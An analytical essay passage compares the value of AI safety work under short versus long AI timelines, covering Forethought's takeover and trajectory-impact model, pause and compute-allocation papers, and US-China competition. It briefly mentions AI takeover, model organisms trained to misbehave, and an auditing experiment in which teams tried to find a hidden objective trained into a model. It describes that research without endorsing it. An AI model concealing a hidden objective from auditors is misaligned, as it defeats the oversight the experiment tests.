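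Firefighting weights each timeline by its chance of failure, 1 − P, while playing to your outs weights it by its chance of success, P. On the logistic curve, leverage is proportional to P(1 − P). Playing to your outs therefore gives roughly the right weights when success is unlikely on every timeline, because 1 − P hardly varies, and firefighting does when success is likely on every timeline, because P hardly varies. Suppose someone thinks the chance of success is 50% if AI arrives early and 90% if it arrives late. Playing to her outs would give too much weight to late timelines, which make up most of the worlds that survive but where her help makes less difference.

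Someone pessimistic about early AI could also try to delay it. Ladish's list of possible outs includes policies that give people more time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that reducing other threats to humanity might let people safely delay superintelligence if researchers need longer to make it safe. In the example with chances of 2% and 50%, delaying AI until the late date in one of every ten early cases would raise the average chance across all ten from 2% to 6.8%, which may be more than research aimed at the early date could ever achieve.

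### What more people cannot speed up

Some projects fail on a short timeline, even with plenty of people, because their steps must be done in order and take too long. In his 2014 essay, Ord called this serial depth and compared it to building a skyscraper, where each storey can be built only after the one below. Deep research can also require a long series of results. He cited *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on why adding programmers to a late software project often makes it later.

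The simplest model divides a project into a serial part, which takes s years however many people join, and w person-years of work that people can share. With n people, it takes

T = s + w/n

years. If s is 1 and w is 20, ten people finish in three years and forty in eighteen months, but no number of people can finish in less than a year. With a two-year deadline, the project needs twenty people, and a team of fifteen gains nothing from a sixteenth unless four more join.

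Ord said he was less certain about serial depth than about anything else in his essay. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. That is a small part of the 25 to 35 years he was considering in 2014, but it is all the time between Forethought's note and the end of 2027. In MIRI's dialogue, Coral gives a rough estimate that a secure version of a new kind of system would take at least two years or 50% longer than a careless one, whichever is less, even if both teams have the same people and tools. She calls this a very optimistic minimum.

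Good ideas can also take years to find and to become acceptable. Ord told Wiblin that the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nuclear-capable bombers by sawing them in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks people find solutions like this only after considering a problem for a long time. He said many people who now call an AI treaty impossible to verify have spent less than a day on the question. A larger team might have thought of sawing up the bombers sooner, but the governments would still have needed time to get used to the idea of destroying aircraft they had already built.

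AI labour could shorten the part of a project that can be divided among workers. Forethought points out that once an AI system can do a job, an employer can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without recruiting anyone. AI could also get through some serial steps faster than people can, such as writing code or checking a proof. Copies are less useful when a step depends on events that haven't happened yet, which Ord notes no number of copies can experience. He estimates that a superintelligent system might still need six months to 20 years to match senior people in some jobs, depending on the job. Researchers who delegate their work to AI may also miss the understanding they would have gained from doing it.

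On a 2027 timeline, people may have little time to use AI labour between the automation of AI research and the arrival of superintelligence, but work done beforehand could make that time more productive. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete research programme can be worth starting, because people could later ask AIs to continue it. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AIs' judgment about what to study. Some long projects therefore depend less on a long timeline, but a flawed programme could misdirect the AIs, and people would still need time to check the results.

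### When influence runs out

Work may come too late to help even if it is finished before transformative AI arrives. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in AI development during takeoff. In its main scenario, a one-month pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard, the risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, by 0.117. On the usual definition of hazard, that would raise a 50% chance of survival to about 56%. The benefit shrinks as takeoff proceeds, and from month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good. By then, the existing system is dangerous to keep running, and little future risk remains for new knowledge to prevent.

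How people use a pause affects its value more than it affects when pausing stops helping. If they move research computing power into safety, they learn 2.16 times as fast, and a one-month pause at the start lowers the hazard by 0.255. Even so, a pause stops helping at month 16.7, less than a month later than it otherwise would. The result could reverse if stronger AI systems made safety research much more productive, since people would then learn more from a later pause.

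*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also favours an early start. In its model, the probability of catastrophe is 75% by default, and spending the largest feasible constant share of computing power on safety, 14.77%, lowers it to about 58%. A schedule that starts with more than a third and then cuts back lowers it much further. Early safety work takes little away from customers, because companies have less computing power and weaker models to divert, and it protects against nearly all the danger of the takeoff period. The paper compares only a limited set of schedules, so its results illustrate the advantage of starting early but don't prove that doing so is the best policy.

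Losing influence before the timeline ends matters most when the timeline is short. If people can no longer change much during the final year, they lose half of a two-year timeline but only a tenth of a ten-year one. A project that needs at least a year because its steps must be done one after another would then have no time to spare on the two-year timeline.

People could also still influence the outcome after the usual milestones have passed. Greenblatt thinks there is a 50% chance that companies will fully automate AI research within about five years. But according to *Timelines to what?*, he recently endorsed a rough split that puts 15% of the importance of decisions about AI before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. On those figures, a project that finishes in 2034 could still matter even if AI research is fully automated by 2031, provided people are still making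 the decisions.

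## Do we know better what to do, and whom to influence, if AI comes soon?

A given amount of work is more valuable when it addresses the right problem and reaches the right decision-makers. Both are easier to achieve if AI comes soon. Someone preparing for AI to arrive in 2027 already knows roughly which companies, methods and officials will matter, and can run experiments on current models. By 2045, developers may not even train AI in roughly the way they do now.

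This predictability is one of Delaney's reasons for acting on shorter timelines. If AI arrives only after a long AI winter, and through something other than large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT), he thinks it is less clear what anyone should do today. The balance of power between countries is also harder to predict in that case.

How well we can predict what to do and whom to influence depends on how transformative AI arrives, as well as when. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes a "silent" path, on which AI speeds up its own development while governments and other institutions remain much as they are. It also describes a "turbocharged economy" path, on which AI is already a far bigger political issue by the time anyone can build human-level systems, and it is unclear which AI issues will dominate. The predictability argument is therefore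 strongest if the timeline is short and the path is silent.

### Nearsightedness

In 2014 Ord described our view of the future as nearsighted. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to deal with it. He imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI was not the most important risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Nobody could blame her for not foreseeing this, but she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew.

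Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later. A few moderate risks can combine to produce a loss that large. If each of the four possibilities had an independent 44% chance of making her decade of work useless, the chance that none of them did would be 0.56⁴, or about 10%. Ord's figure is a guess, though, and he was thinking of a risk decades away.

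His argument was about when to work, but it becomes one about leverage for someone who has to use her time now, because she can foresee the problems of 2027 fairly well and those of 2045 hardly at all. Cotton-Barratt's relevance ratio measures this difference in leverage, and the highest estimate he collected was 3, well short of tenfold.

Greenblatt adds a psychological reason to focus on short timelines. He finds it easier to work in "near mode", the practical, detailed way people think about things close at hand, and expects this to protect people from some biases. Someone planning for next spring has to ask who will run an experiment and on which computers, while someone planning for 2045 can simply assume that governments will cooperate. This is plausible, but he cites no evidence for it. Vivid detail can also make a story about 2027 feel more certain than it is.

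### Closer to the event, or longer to learn

If AI arrives later, we also have more time to find out what to do about it. Forethought describes current understanding of superhuman AI as very basic. Researchers have analysed some of the possible dangers in depth, at least publicly, only in the last few years. Two examples are AI-assisted coups and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of society bit by bit. In another decade or two, we might find much better ways to help.

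In his 2020 thread, Kokotajlo suspected there was "something fishy" about counting this in favour of long timelines. If AI is far away, people know less about it today and would need years to see it as clearly as they would now if it were close. He felt the two effects roughly cancelled out, but wasn't sure.

He would be right about the decisive period if knowledge depended only on how close AI's arrival was, but people also learn things that don't depend on being close, such as better experimental methods or a more mature theory of how AI systems form goals. Whoever faces transformative AI in 2045 will therefore probably know more in total than whoever faces it in 2027, even if researchers two years before either arrival would learn the same amount from being close.

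But someone deciding what to do today can't use that later knowledge. Suppose 60% of the work done two years before AI arrives turns out to be relevant, but only 10% of the work done twenty years before. Suppose also that better methods will double the value of each relevant hour by 2043. If a relevant hour now has a value of 1, then an hour spent today has an expected value of 0.6 if it's aimed at AI arriving in 2027 and 0.1 if it's aimed at 2045, while an hour spent in 2043 and aimed at 2045 has an expected value of 1.2. So even if Kokotajlo's two effects cancel out for the community's overall prospects, the next hour of direct work could still be worth more if timelines are short.

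Another participant in the thread doubted that foreseeing events more clearly helps much. They argued that a small action in a chaotic system can eventually lead to almost any outcome, but nobody can calculate which one, while its effects over a short period are easier to calculate but smaller. Kokotajlo replied that on a short timeline all the important events happen in the next few years, so people have plenty to influence. A sceptic in the thread answered that if companies have a strong financial incentive to build AI and the technical pieces are public, stopping them would be very hard.

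### The world of 2035

In 2026 Ord described how different the world might be if transformative AI arrived in 2035. Two more American presidential elections would have passed. The core technology could be different, since neither LLMs nor the transformer, the design behind them, existed nine years before he wrote. A burst investment bubble might have wiped out today's leading AI companies. American limits on chip exports might have backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry, which it would have had 13 years to do. China might have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Unemployment could be in double digits, and the public could have strong feelings about AI. People who had warned of catastrophe might have lost credibility because it hadn't come.

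Ord concluded that people who take such timelines seriously should be less keen on plans tailored to the present and more open to ideas that wouldn't work today. They should be slower to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the companies and governments, and should spend less time following AI news. This fits his 2014 point that money, political influence and committed supporters are less affected by nearsightedness because people can redirect them later.

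In Ord's picture, tailored work is less valuable the later AI comes, but researchers can also do more general work. Suppose a researcher could design a safety procedure for one particular company, which would have a 30% chance of adopting it. The company has a 40% chance of building transformative AI first if it comes early and a 10% chance if it comes late. The chance that the first developer uses her procedure is then 12% on the early timeline and 3% on the late one. She could instead develop a general method that has an 8% chance of adoption by whichever developer comes first. She should tailor her work if she is aiming at early AI and generalise if she is aiming at late AI. Comparing 12% with 3% would exaggerate the advantage of the early timeline, because her best option for the late one gives 8%.

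Even someone who can accurately predict who will be in office in 2027 may have little they can do in Washington. Delaney notes that someone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to calls for AI safety regulation may have better political prospects on a longer timeline.

### How early safety research has held up

If nearsightedness were as severe as Ord guessed, most safety research from before LLMs should have turned out to be of little use. Nobody seems to have measured how useful it was, and the people who have assessed it disagree.

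Those who worried early were right about AI's importance. Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), recalls attending an effective altruism conference in 2015 and writing an article for Vox that treated the movement's interest in AI as a possible wrong turn. He now says he was plainly wrong. He credits the people he met there with being open to the idea that AI could matter enormously and improve quickly, rather than with any exact forecast. (Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the field.)

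It is easier to know that something will matter than to know what to do about it. A commenter on Matthews's essay accepted that the community had been right about AI's progress, but couldn't name a breakthrough that MIRI's 25 years of work had produced in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He suspected that companies would have studied the inner workings of their models anyway, because customers don't want a black box. Another commenter pointed to Redwood Research's pioneering work on control. But Redwood is about five years old, so its success is better evidence for working close to AI's arrival than for starting decades ahead.

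*What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, considers some early forecasts vindicated so far. It credits Paul Christiano, one of the field's most influential thinkers, with arguing in 2018 that takeoff would be much slower than Yudkowsky expected, and with taking seriously the possibility that companies would build human-level AI without any fundamentally new insight into intelligence.

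The research that followed was relevant too, but its effects are harder to judge. Around 2018 Christiano and others proposed ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard to check directly. Much of their engineering effort went into reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT used the technique, and its launch drew many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano has argued that the technique wasn't very important to ChatGPT's success, while *What just happened?* argues that it was, and that safety researchers helped to speed up the race they feared. These researchers foresaw the right technology several years ahead, but people still dispute whether their work made things better or worse.

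Some of the older, more theoretical work may still be useful. The same history concludes that agent foundations, the abstract study of goals and rational action that MIRI pursued, may be a promising way to align systems built with today's methods. Ord also allowed that early research could be worth doing to find out whether a risk is real or to win academic respect for the subject. Theoretical work that engineers never use might also have drawn students into the field.

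Safety research has become easier to test now that capable systems exist. According to 80,000 Hours' July 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, safety work for years mostly meant theorising or trying to persuade others to care, but now people often know whether they have solved the problem they set out to solve. Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, listed 39 projects he wanted to see happen. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has an interest in presenting the company's work as productive.

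His examples include "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* compares them to fruit flies in biology, since researchers can test on them whether a safety method works. Researchers still have plenty to test, as *How hard a problem is alignment?* guesses that the field is only 10–20% of the way to a solution.

All this supports Ord's claim that specific work is better done late. It suggests that work is more valuable under short timelines only to the extent that today's systems resemble the ones that will matter. If AI arrives in 2045 and is still developed from today's LLMs, experiments on current models will have been useful then too.

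### Who can reach the developers?

People worried about AI risk currently have unusual access to the companies building it, and Forethought notes that many of them work at the leading developers or collaborate with them. New safety methods are therefore more likely to be used, and unusual concerns, such as whether AI systems might be sentient, are more likely to be considered. On a longer timeline, a government may run the leading project, and Forethought expects its decision-makers to be harder to reach, even with the extra years to make political connections. If the leading project is Chinese, Forethought expects influence to fall further.

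Kokotajlo made a similar argument in 2020. He pictured his ideas passing from person to person until they reached someone who could act on them. This chain was short in America, where his former boss shared a house with a top researcher at OpenAI, and much longer in China. He expected the American chain to lengthen as power moved to governments and large corporations.

A critic asked how anyone could know which company would build transformative AI, when many rich firms, including trading companies, had reasons to invest in large-scale machine learning. Kokotajlo replied that if it arrived within seven years, by November 2027, the rough odds were 40% OpenAI, 20% DeepMind and 40% somebody else. So far the forecast looks decent but incomplete. Both companies are still among the leaders, but Anthropic, which *What just happened?* counts as the third, was founded only in 2021. People who wanted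 to influence the leading companies still had access to Anthropic, because most of its founders came from the same circles. Personal ties can stay useful even when a forecast misses a company, at least while people move between a few firms in one country.

Having contacts at a company doesn't guarantee influence over what it does, and recent evidence on such influence is mixed. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a range of outside testers. The index gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), those three and Alibaba were the only companies of the nine graded that didn't answer the institute's survey. The low grades may partly reflect the lack of disclosure itself, since graders can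 give less credit to a company that discloses little. Still, a forecaster who expects one of these four to build transformative AI shouldn't assume that outsiders will have much access, even on a short timeline. xAI is American and Mistral is French, so Chinese control isn't the only obstacle.

Technical access matters as well. Commenters on Matthews's essay discussed an experiment in which four teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, much as a developer would. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, like many outside auditors, and it failed to find the objective.

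People inside the companies have more direct influence, but there are few jobs there. *15 levers to influence frontier AI companies* counts about 6,600 positions at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI combined in 2025, all of them hard to get. Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that researchers at AI companies have unusual power over their employers because people with the right doctorates are scarce. Outsiders can help safety-minded employees by creating public pressure, which the employees can cite when they ask for changes.

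Karnofsky compares influencing AI companies to the campaign for cage-free eggs. Advocates found that a handful of protesters could get a company to promise better conditions for hens, and he estimates that companies have kept at least about half of those promises. He says this works only because the changes are cheap. He hopes AI companies will adopt inexpensive safety measures too, but he doesn't expect the people pushing for those measures to control how fast AI advances. He thinks progress would slow only a little if everyone who shared his worries left the industry.

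AI companies can also influence the people who have access to them. *What just happened?* found no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano during his time there. Its author remembers downvoting a post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, apparently out of fear of alienating OpenAI. If people keep their access by staying quiet, they may influence the companies less than the companies influence them.

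How much influence a person would lose on a longer timeline depends on where her influence comes from now. One participant in Kokotajlo's thread told him that his influence needn't follow America's share of the total, just as a person's income can rise while the economy shrinks. A safety researcher at Anthropic could lose most of her influence if a government project overtook the company. Someone who publishes methods that any developer can use would lose much less, and a civil servant might gain influence.

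## Is the future that would be saved worth as much?

Suppose somebody persuades an AI company to adopt a safeguard that prevents an AI takeover. How much good this does depends on what people do with the future it saves. They might build a flourishing civilisation, or a dictator might use the same AI systems to rule permanently. In a 2015 model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that averting a catastrophe early was worth the same as averting one late. The main contribution of Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor's January 2026 note for Forethought was to drop that assumption and ask which timeline is likely to lead to the best future if there is no takeover.

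### Two ways to add value

Forethought distinguishes two kinds of impact. Takeover impact comes from lowering the risk that AI takes over. It equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if AI doesn't take over. Trajectory impact comes from improving that future, for example by preventing a coup carried out with AI. It equals the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

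The expected value of the future can be drawn as the area of a rectangle, P × K. The height, P, is the chance of avoiding AI takeover, and the width, K, is the value of the future if takeover is avoided. K runs from 0, the value of a future under AI control, to 1, the value of the best achievable future. Lowering the risk of takeover adds a strip along the top, and improving the future without takeover adds a strip down the side.

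If P is 70% and K is 0.2, the area is 0.14. Raising P to 80% adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Raising K to 0.25 instead adds 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. Doing both adds 0.06, slightly more than the two gains separately, because the side strip is now taller. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter edition of the note, has a formula for this. In slightly different notation, it is

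gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

where 0 marks the values without the action and 1 the values with it. The formula assumes that nobody can affect how good the future is after a takeover.

A researcher who can lower takeover risk by one percentage point on any timeline therefore does the most good on the timeline where K is highest. The success curve doesn't reflect this, because it shows only how far she can move P on each timeline.

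### The estimate

To estimate K, Taylor and MacAskill assumed that nearly all the expected value of the future lies in outcomes close to the best achievable one. They then broke the chance of reaching such an outcome into four factors, each conditional on avoiding takeover and on the factors before it:

- Avoiding extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources.
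- Avoiding other catastrophes over roughly the next century, such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers, that would cause extinction or do lasting damage to civilisation.
- Giving power to enough people with good-enough values, meaning values that would lead them close to the best outcome if they reflected well.
- Avoiding failures of reflection and aggregation. People might fix their values too early or suppress important truths, or groups with different values might threaten one another instead of trading.

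A fifth factor was the chance of a near-best future once all this has gone well. Forethought had no strong view on how this chance varies with the date, and set it to 1 throughout.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
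| Good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or aggregation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product, as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product, recomputed | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Five of the six products match the printed values exactly or very closely. Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the printed 0.14, and rounding the factors to the nearest percentage point can't explain the difference. Using 0.157 doesn't change the order of her three dates.

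Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates both make a given reduction in risk most valuable on a 2035 timeline. Dividing the printed products gives the thresholds that Forethought reports: to do as much good on a 2027 timeline as on a 2035 one, someone would need to achieve a risk reduction 29% larger on Taylor's figures and 54% larger on MacAskill's (31% and 56% using the recomputed products). For example, lowering the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Favouring 2045 over 2035 would require a reduction 93% larger on Taylor's printed figures and 58% larger on MacAskill's (75% and 62% recomputed).

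Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates of how good the future is likely to be differ by a factor of three to five, depending on the date. A difference in overall level doesn't affect the comparison between dates, which depends only on the ratios among each estimator's own figures. But those ratios differ too. Taylor's recomputed figures make the 2027 future about a third more valuable than the 2045 one, while MacAskill's make the two almost equal.

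These thresholds are small compared with some estimates of the effect of neglectedness. If total safety work grows by 10–25% a year, the 1/x rule makes an extra unit of work worth 2.1 to 6 times as much in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case. Dividing by MacAskill's 1.54 still leaves an advantage of 1.4 to 3.9 times. If returns fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/√x, the advantage before dividing is only 1.5 to 2.4 times, and dividing by 1.54 would eliminate it at the lower end. Forethought thinks well-informed people who can start work immediately plausibly meet the threshold, though it reaches a different conclusion about money.

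### Why 2035 comes out ahead

The main argument for a later date is that takeoff would be slower, which would give institutions more time to respond. Forethought expects the extra time to help most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming. It ranks catastrophes such as pandemics first, followed by concentration of power, damage to public reasoning and the corruption of human values.

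A fast takeoff could give one company or government a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else can resist it. A small group that controlled the leading project could then seize power. Taylor puts the chance that the United States gains such an advantage at 85% on a 2027 timeline, and the chance of a coup if it does at 22%. On a 2045 timeline, her estimates fall to 35% and 7%. Her estimate of China's chance of a decisive advantage rises from 10% on the earlier timeline to 50% on the later one, and she thinks a Chinese advantage would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time.

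Multiplying these out gives a total risk of 23.7% for 2027, with nearly four-fifths of it coming from the US. For 2045 the total is 27.5%, slightly above the 25% in her table, and about nine-tenths of it comes from China. The risk is lowest in between, at 20.5%, when American coups are less likely than in 2027 and a Chinese lead is less likely than in 2045.

Forethought says extreme concentration of power is the main thing that lowers the value of the future on short timelines. In the table, though, moving from 2027 to 2035 improves the chance of avoiding it by only 5% for Taylor and 8% for MacAskill. The chance of good-enough values improves by 14% and 22%, and the chance of avoiding reflection and aggregation failures by 10% and 21%. Part of the explanation is that power can be very concentrated without meeting the definition of extreme. A world where a hundred people control nearly everything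 doesn't meet that definition, but it may well have reflection and aggregation failures.

On the third factor, Taylor thinks the haste of a short timeline also makes people particularly likely to lock in values that are not quite right, for instance by handing decisions to AI systems trained on hastily chosen values. On the fourth, however, a society that has already survived a fast takeoff without a coup or a takeover has probably shown more competence than one that faced an easier, slower version. Taylor therefore somewhat raises the estimate of how well short-timeline societies would handle the problems still ahead of them.

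But most of the advantage of 2035 comes from the third and fourth factors, for which the authors give the least reasoning. Taylor describes her figures for both as illegible guesses, and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the fourth. If Taylor had given 2027 the same chances as 2035 on those two factors, raising them by eight and five percentage points respectively, the advantage of 2035 would have shrunk from 31% to about 4%.

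Waiting longer for superintelligence could also add risk. Forethought suggests that the period before superintelligence may carry an unusually high background risk each year, because early AI could help people make biological weapons before the defences that superintelligence might provide exist. War may also be most likely just before one side gains a decisive advantage. All else equal, it would be better for this period to be short. This has little effect on the estimate, as Taylor's chance of avoiding such catastrophes falls by only one point between 2027 and 2035. On her figures, the additional risk would have to be about 3.3% a year over those eight years to cancel the whole advantage of 2035, which is far more than either estimator suggests.

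A larger question is whether only near-best futures should count. The estimate treats every other future without a takeover or catastrophe as worth almost nothing. If those futures are instead half as good as the best, the advantage of 2035 over 2027 drops to about 5% on Taylor's figures and 1–2% on MacAskill's. Someone who thinks an ordinary, peaceful future would have most of the value that could be saved can therefore largely ignore this part of the argument.

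Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge that their ranking is fragile. They initially expected later futures to be more valuable, because short timelines seemed so chaotic. After making the estimate, they found this far from obvious, mostly because they hadn't appreciated how much more likely China is to lead on longer timelines. They add that a slightly different model, or estimates made on another day, could easily have put the 2027 future first. Forethought therefore considers the conceptual point, that K belongs in the calculation, more important than the numbers.

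### Is China more likely to lead later?

MacAskill puts the chance that the United States beats China to transformative AI at 95% on a 2027 timeline, 80% on a 2035 timeline and 50% on a 2045 timeline. Forethought gives three reasons for the decline: Chinese companies have more time to catch up, China may learn to make advanced chips at home, and a later takeoff is more likely to depend on producing chips in huge numbers, which Chinese industry might be especially good at.

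By some measures, China had nearly caught up with the US in AI in 2026. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported that in October the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% on LiveBench, a test of general reasoning, down from 15% earlier in the year. But it also reported that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, and that the best of them ranked sixth.

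The gap looks larger and steadier when measured in time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so China's gap may have been somewhat smaller recently, but the open-weight category also includes models from other countries.

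The lag may now be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimate that it could reach nine months, partly because the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. American companies have also made it harder to train a rival model on their models' output. The best Chinese model scored 47 on another combined index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, and the best American model scored 65. A recent change in how the firm calculates the index accounts for a little of that difference.

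Estimates that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by 3% and by seven months can both be accurate. On LiveBench, they scored 81.1 and 83.4 respectively, but this small difference may hide a larger one on harder tasks. The gap in months is also hard to measure. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Comparing it with the next American model above, the next one below or a fitted trend line gives three different estimates.

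This evidence supports the claim that the United States would probably lead if AI research were automated in 2027, but it is much weaker evidence about 2045. Chinese companies have followed closely since 2023 without overtaking, and three years of model scores are a weak guide to the next twenty. Chips may matter more. Export controls seem to be slowing Chinese companies now, but they also give those companies a reason to switch to domestic hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is trying to switch to Huawei's chips.

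A lead also matters more if takeoff is fast. A seven-month lead could be decisive if AI goes from human level to far beyond it within a year, but not if that takes a decade. MacAskill allows for this by putting the chance that any country gains a decisive advantage at 90% in 2027, falling to 60% in 2045.

The ranking doesn't depend heavily on China's exact odds, at least through their effect on the first factor, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power. If Taylor had given China a 25% chance of a decisive advantage in 2045 and the United States 60%, that factor would have been about 83% instead of 75%. Her 2045 product would then have risen from 0.157 to 0.174, still well below the 0.210 for 2027. China also affects the chances of good values and sound reflection, but the estimate doesn't show by how much.

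### Would a Chinese lead make the future worse?

Forethought assumes that it would. Both estimators put the risk of extreme concentration of power at 50% after a Chinese victory and at 7% to 22% after an American one. Some difference is reasonable, because fewer courts, rival parties and independent newspapers stand in the way of a small group that wants to control everything in a one-party state. But neither estimator gives a detailed argument for a difference this large.

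Taylor's estimate also assumes that the risk of an American coup falls from 22% in 2027 to 7% in 2045, as takeoff slows and the world gets better prepared, while the figure for China stays at roughly 50%. If the Chinese risk fell in the same proportion, it would be about 16% by 2045, and the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power would be about 90% instead of 75%. Eighteen years is also long enough for either country's political system to change. Anyone who doubts that American institutions will last that long would expect less difference between the two countries.

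Taylor herself raises another objection. After superhuman AI arrives, people might face a flood of extremely persuasive ideas, some of them false or harmful, and a state that controls information might protect its citizens from the worst of these. MacAskill credits her with the point and counts it in favour of worlds where China leads, but he still thinks that, overall, the best ideas are more likely to win in an open society. A government that can block harmful ideas could also block true ones that threaten its power.

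The comparison also depends on a view of what is good. MacAskill gives some weight to the possibility that only people already sympathetic to broadly utilitarian ideas (roughly, that everyone's welfare counts equally and more of it is better) have good-enough values. He thinks such people are most likely to hold power on a 2035 timeline. Someone with a different idea of a good future could accept all his political predictions and still rank the timelines differently.

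Even if a Chinese lead would lower K, it would not make all work on long timelines less valuable, because a worse default future leaves more room for improvement. Forethought itself considers building an AI safety community in China more valuable on longer timelines, because it takes years and because China's attitude is more likely to matter by then. Such work could have a large trajectory impact if it reached the people in charge, but outsiders may find it very hard to reach them.

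Delaney weighs the same two considerations without numbers. Longer timelines give people more time to prepare for a flourishing future, which he counts as a reason to act on those timelines. They also make it more likely that autocracies lead, which he counts as a reason against.

### Improving the future instead

Forethought tentatively recommends 2045 for trajectory impact. The default chance of avoiding takeover is probably higher on longer timelines, so an improvement to the future is more likely to matter. If that chance is 60% in 2027 and 85% in 2045, the same improvement is worth about 1.4 times as much in 2045.

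This advantage is limited because the chance of avoiding takeover can't exceed 100%. If someone thinks that chance is already 90% on a 2027 timeline, a later date can make an improvement at most 1.11 times as valuable. Her choice will then depend almost entirely on how much she can improve the future on each timeline, and Forethought is unsure even which timeline allows the larger improvement. People will know more by 2045 and have more money and staff, but they will probably have less influence over the leading AI projects.

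The larger resources are also a reason for doubt, because they may reduce what one more researcher would add. Under the 1/x rule, if five times as much work on preventing coups has been done by 2045 as by 2027, an extra unit of work is worth a fifth as much in 2045. A 1.4-fold advantage in survival is far too small to offset that. The recommendation is therefore stronger for a movement planning its total effort than for a person choosing her next project.

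Greenblatt, who thinks most people should focus on short timelines, finds this the most appealing argument against his position. In a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he divided it into two claims: that a large share of all work should go towards "better futures", roughly what Forethought calls trajectory impact, and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines. He accepted neither, but said he was very uncertain. Both claims would have to be true to count much against a general focus on short timelines. If only the second were true, it would change the plans of a minority of people.

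Another commenter on *Broad Timelines* argued that many people study problems other than alignment on the assumption that AI is far off, and that almost none of their reports ask how anyone would solve those problems on a short timeline. The best answer the commenter had found was to pause AI development. If that description is right, preventing a coup in 2027 is more neglected than preventing an AI takeover in 2027, so trajectory work on short timelines has some leverage that Forethought didn't account for in its recommendation.

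Greenblatt also expected work aimed at short timelines to do little harm if AI comes late. One reader doubted this, because companies such as Anthropic have used the prospect of early AI to justify building more advanced systems. A second reader replied that AI companies would push ahead whatever reasons they gave, and that individual employees couldn't change this. The first answered that people still choose to work for these companies or fund them. If belief in short timelines does speed up the race, some work meant to prevent a takeover could make a sudden takeoff and a subsequent seizure of power more likely, which would lower K.

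### If other dangers continue

The value of preventing a takeover also depends on how long humanity survives afterwards. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) examines this with a model in which each century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk of catastrophe is 20% in every century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century, compared with nearly a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is therefore a hundred times as valuable when the risk in every century is 0.2% as when it is 20%. In this model, high continuing risk makes preventing a catastrophe less valuable, because something else will probably destroy the future soon afterwards, even though people often cite high risk as a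 reason to do this work.

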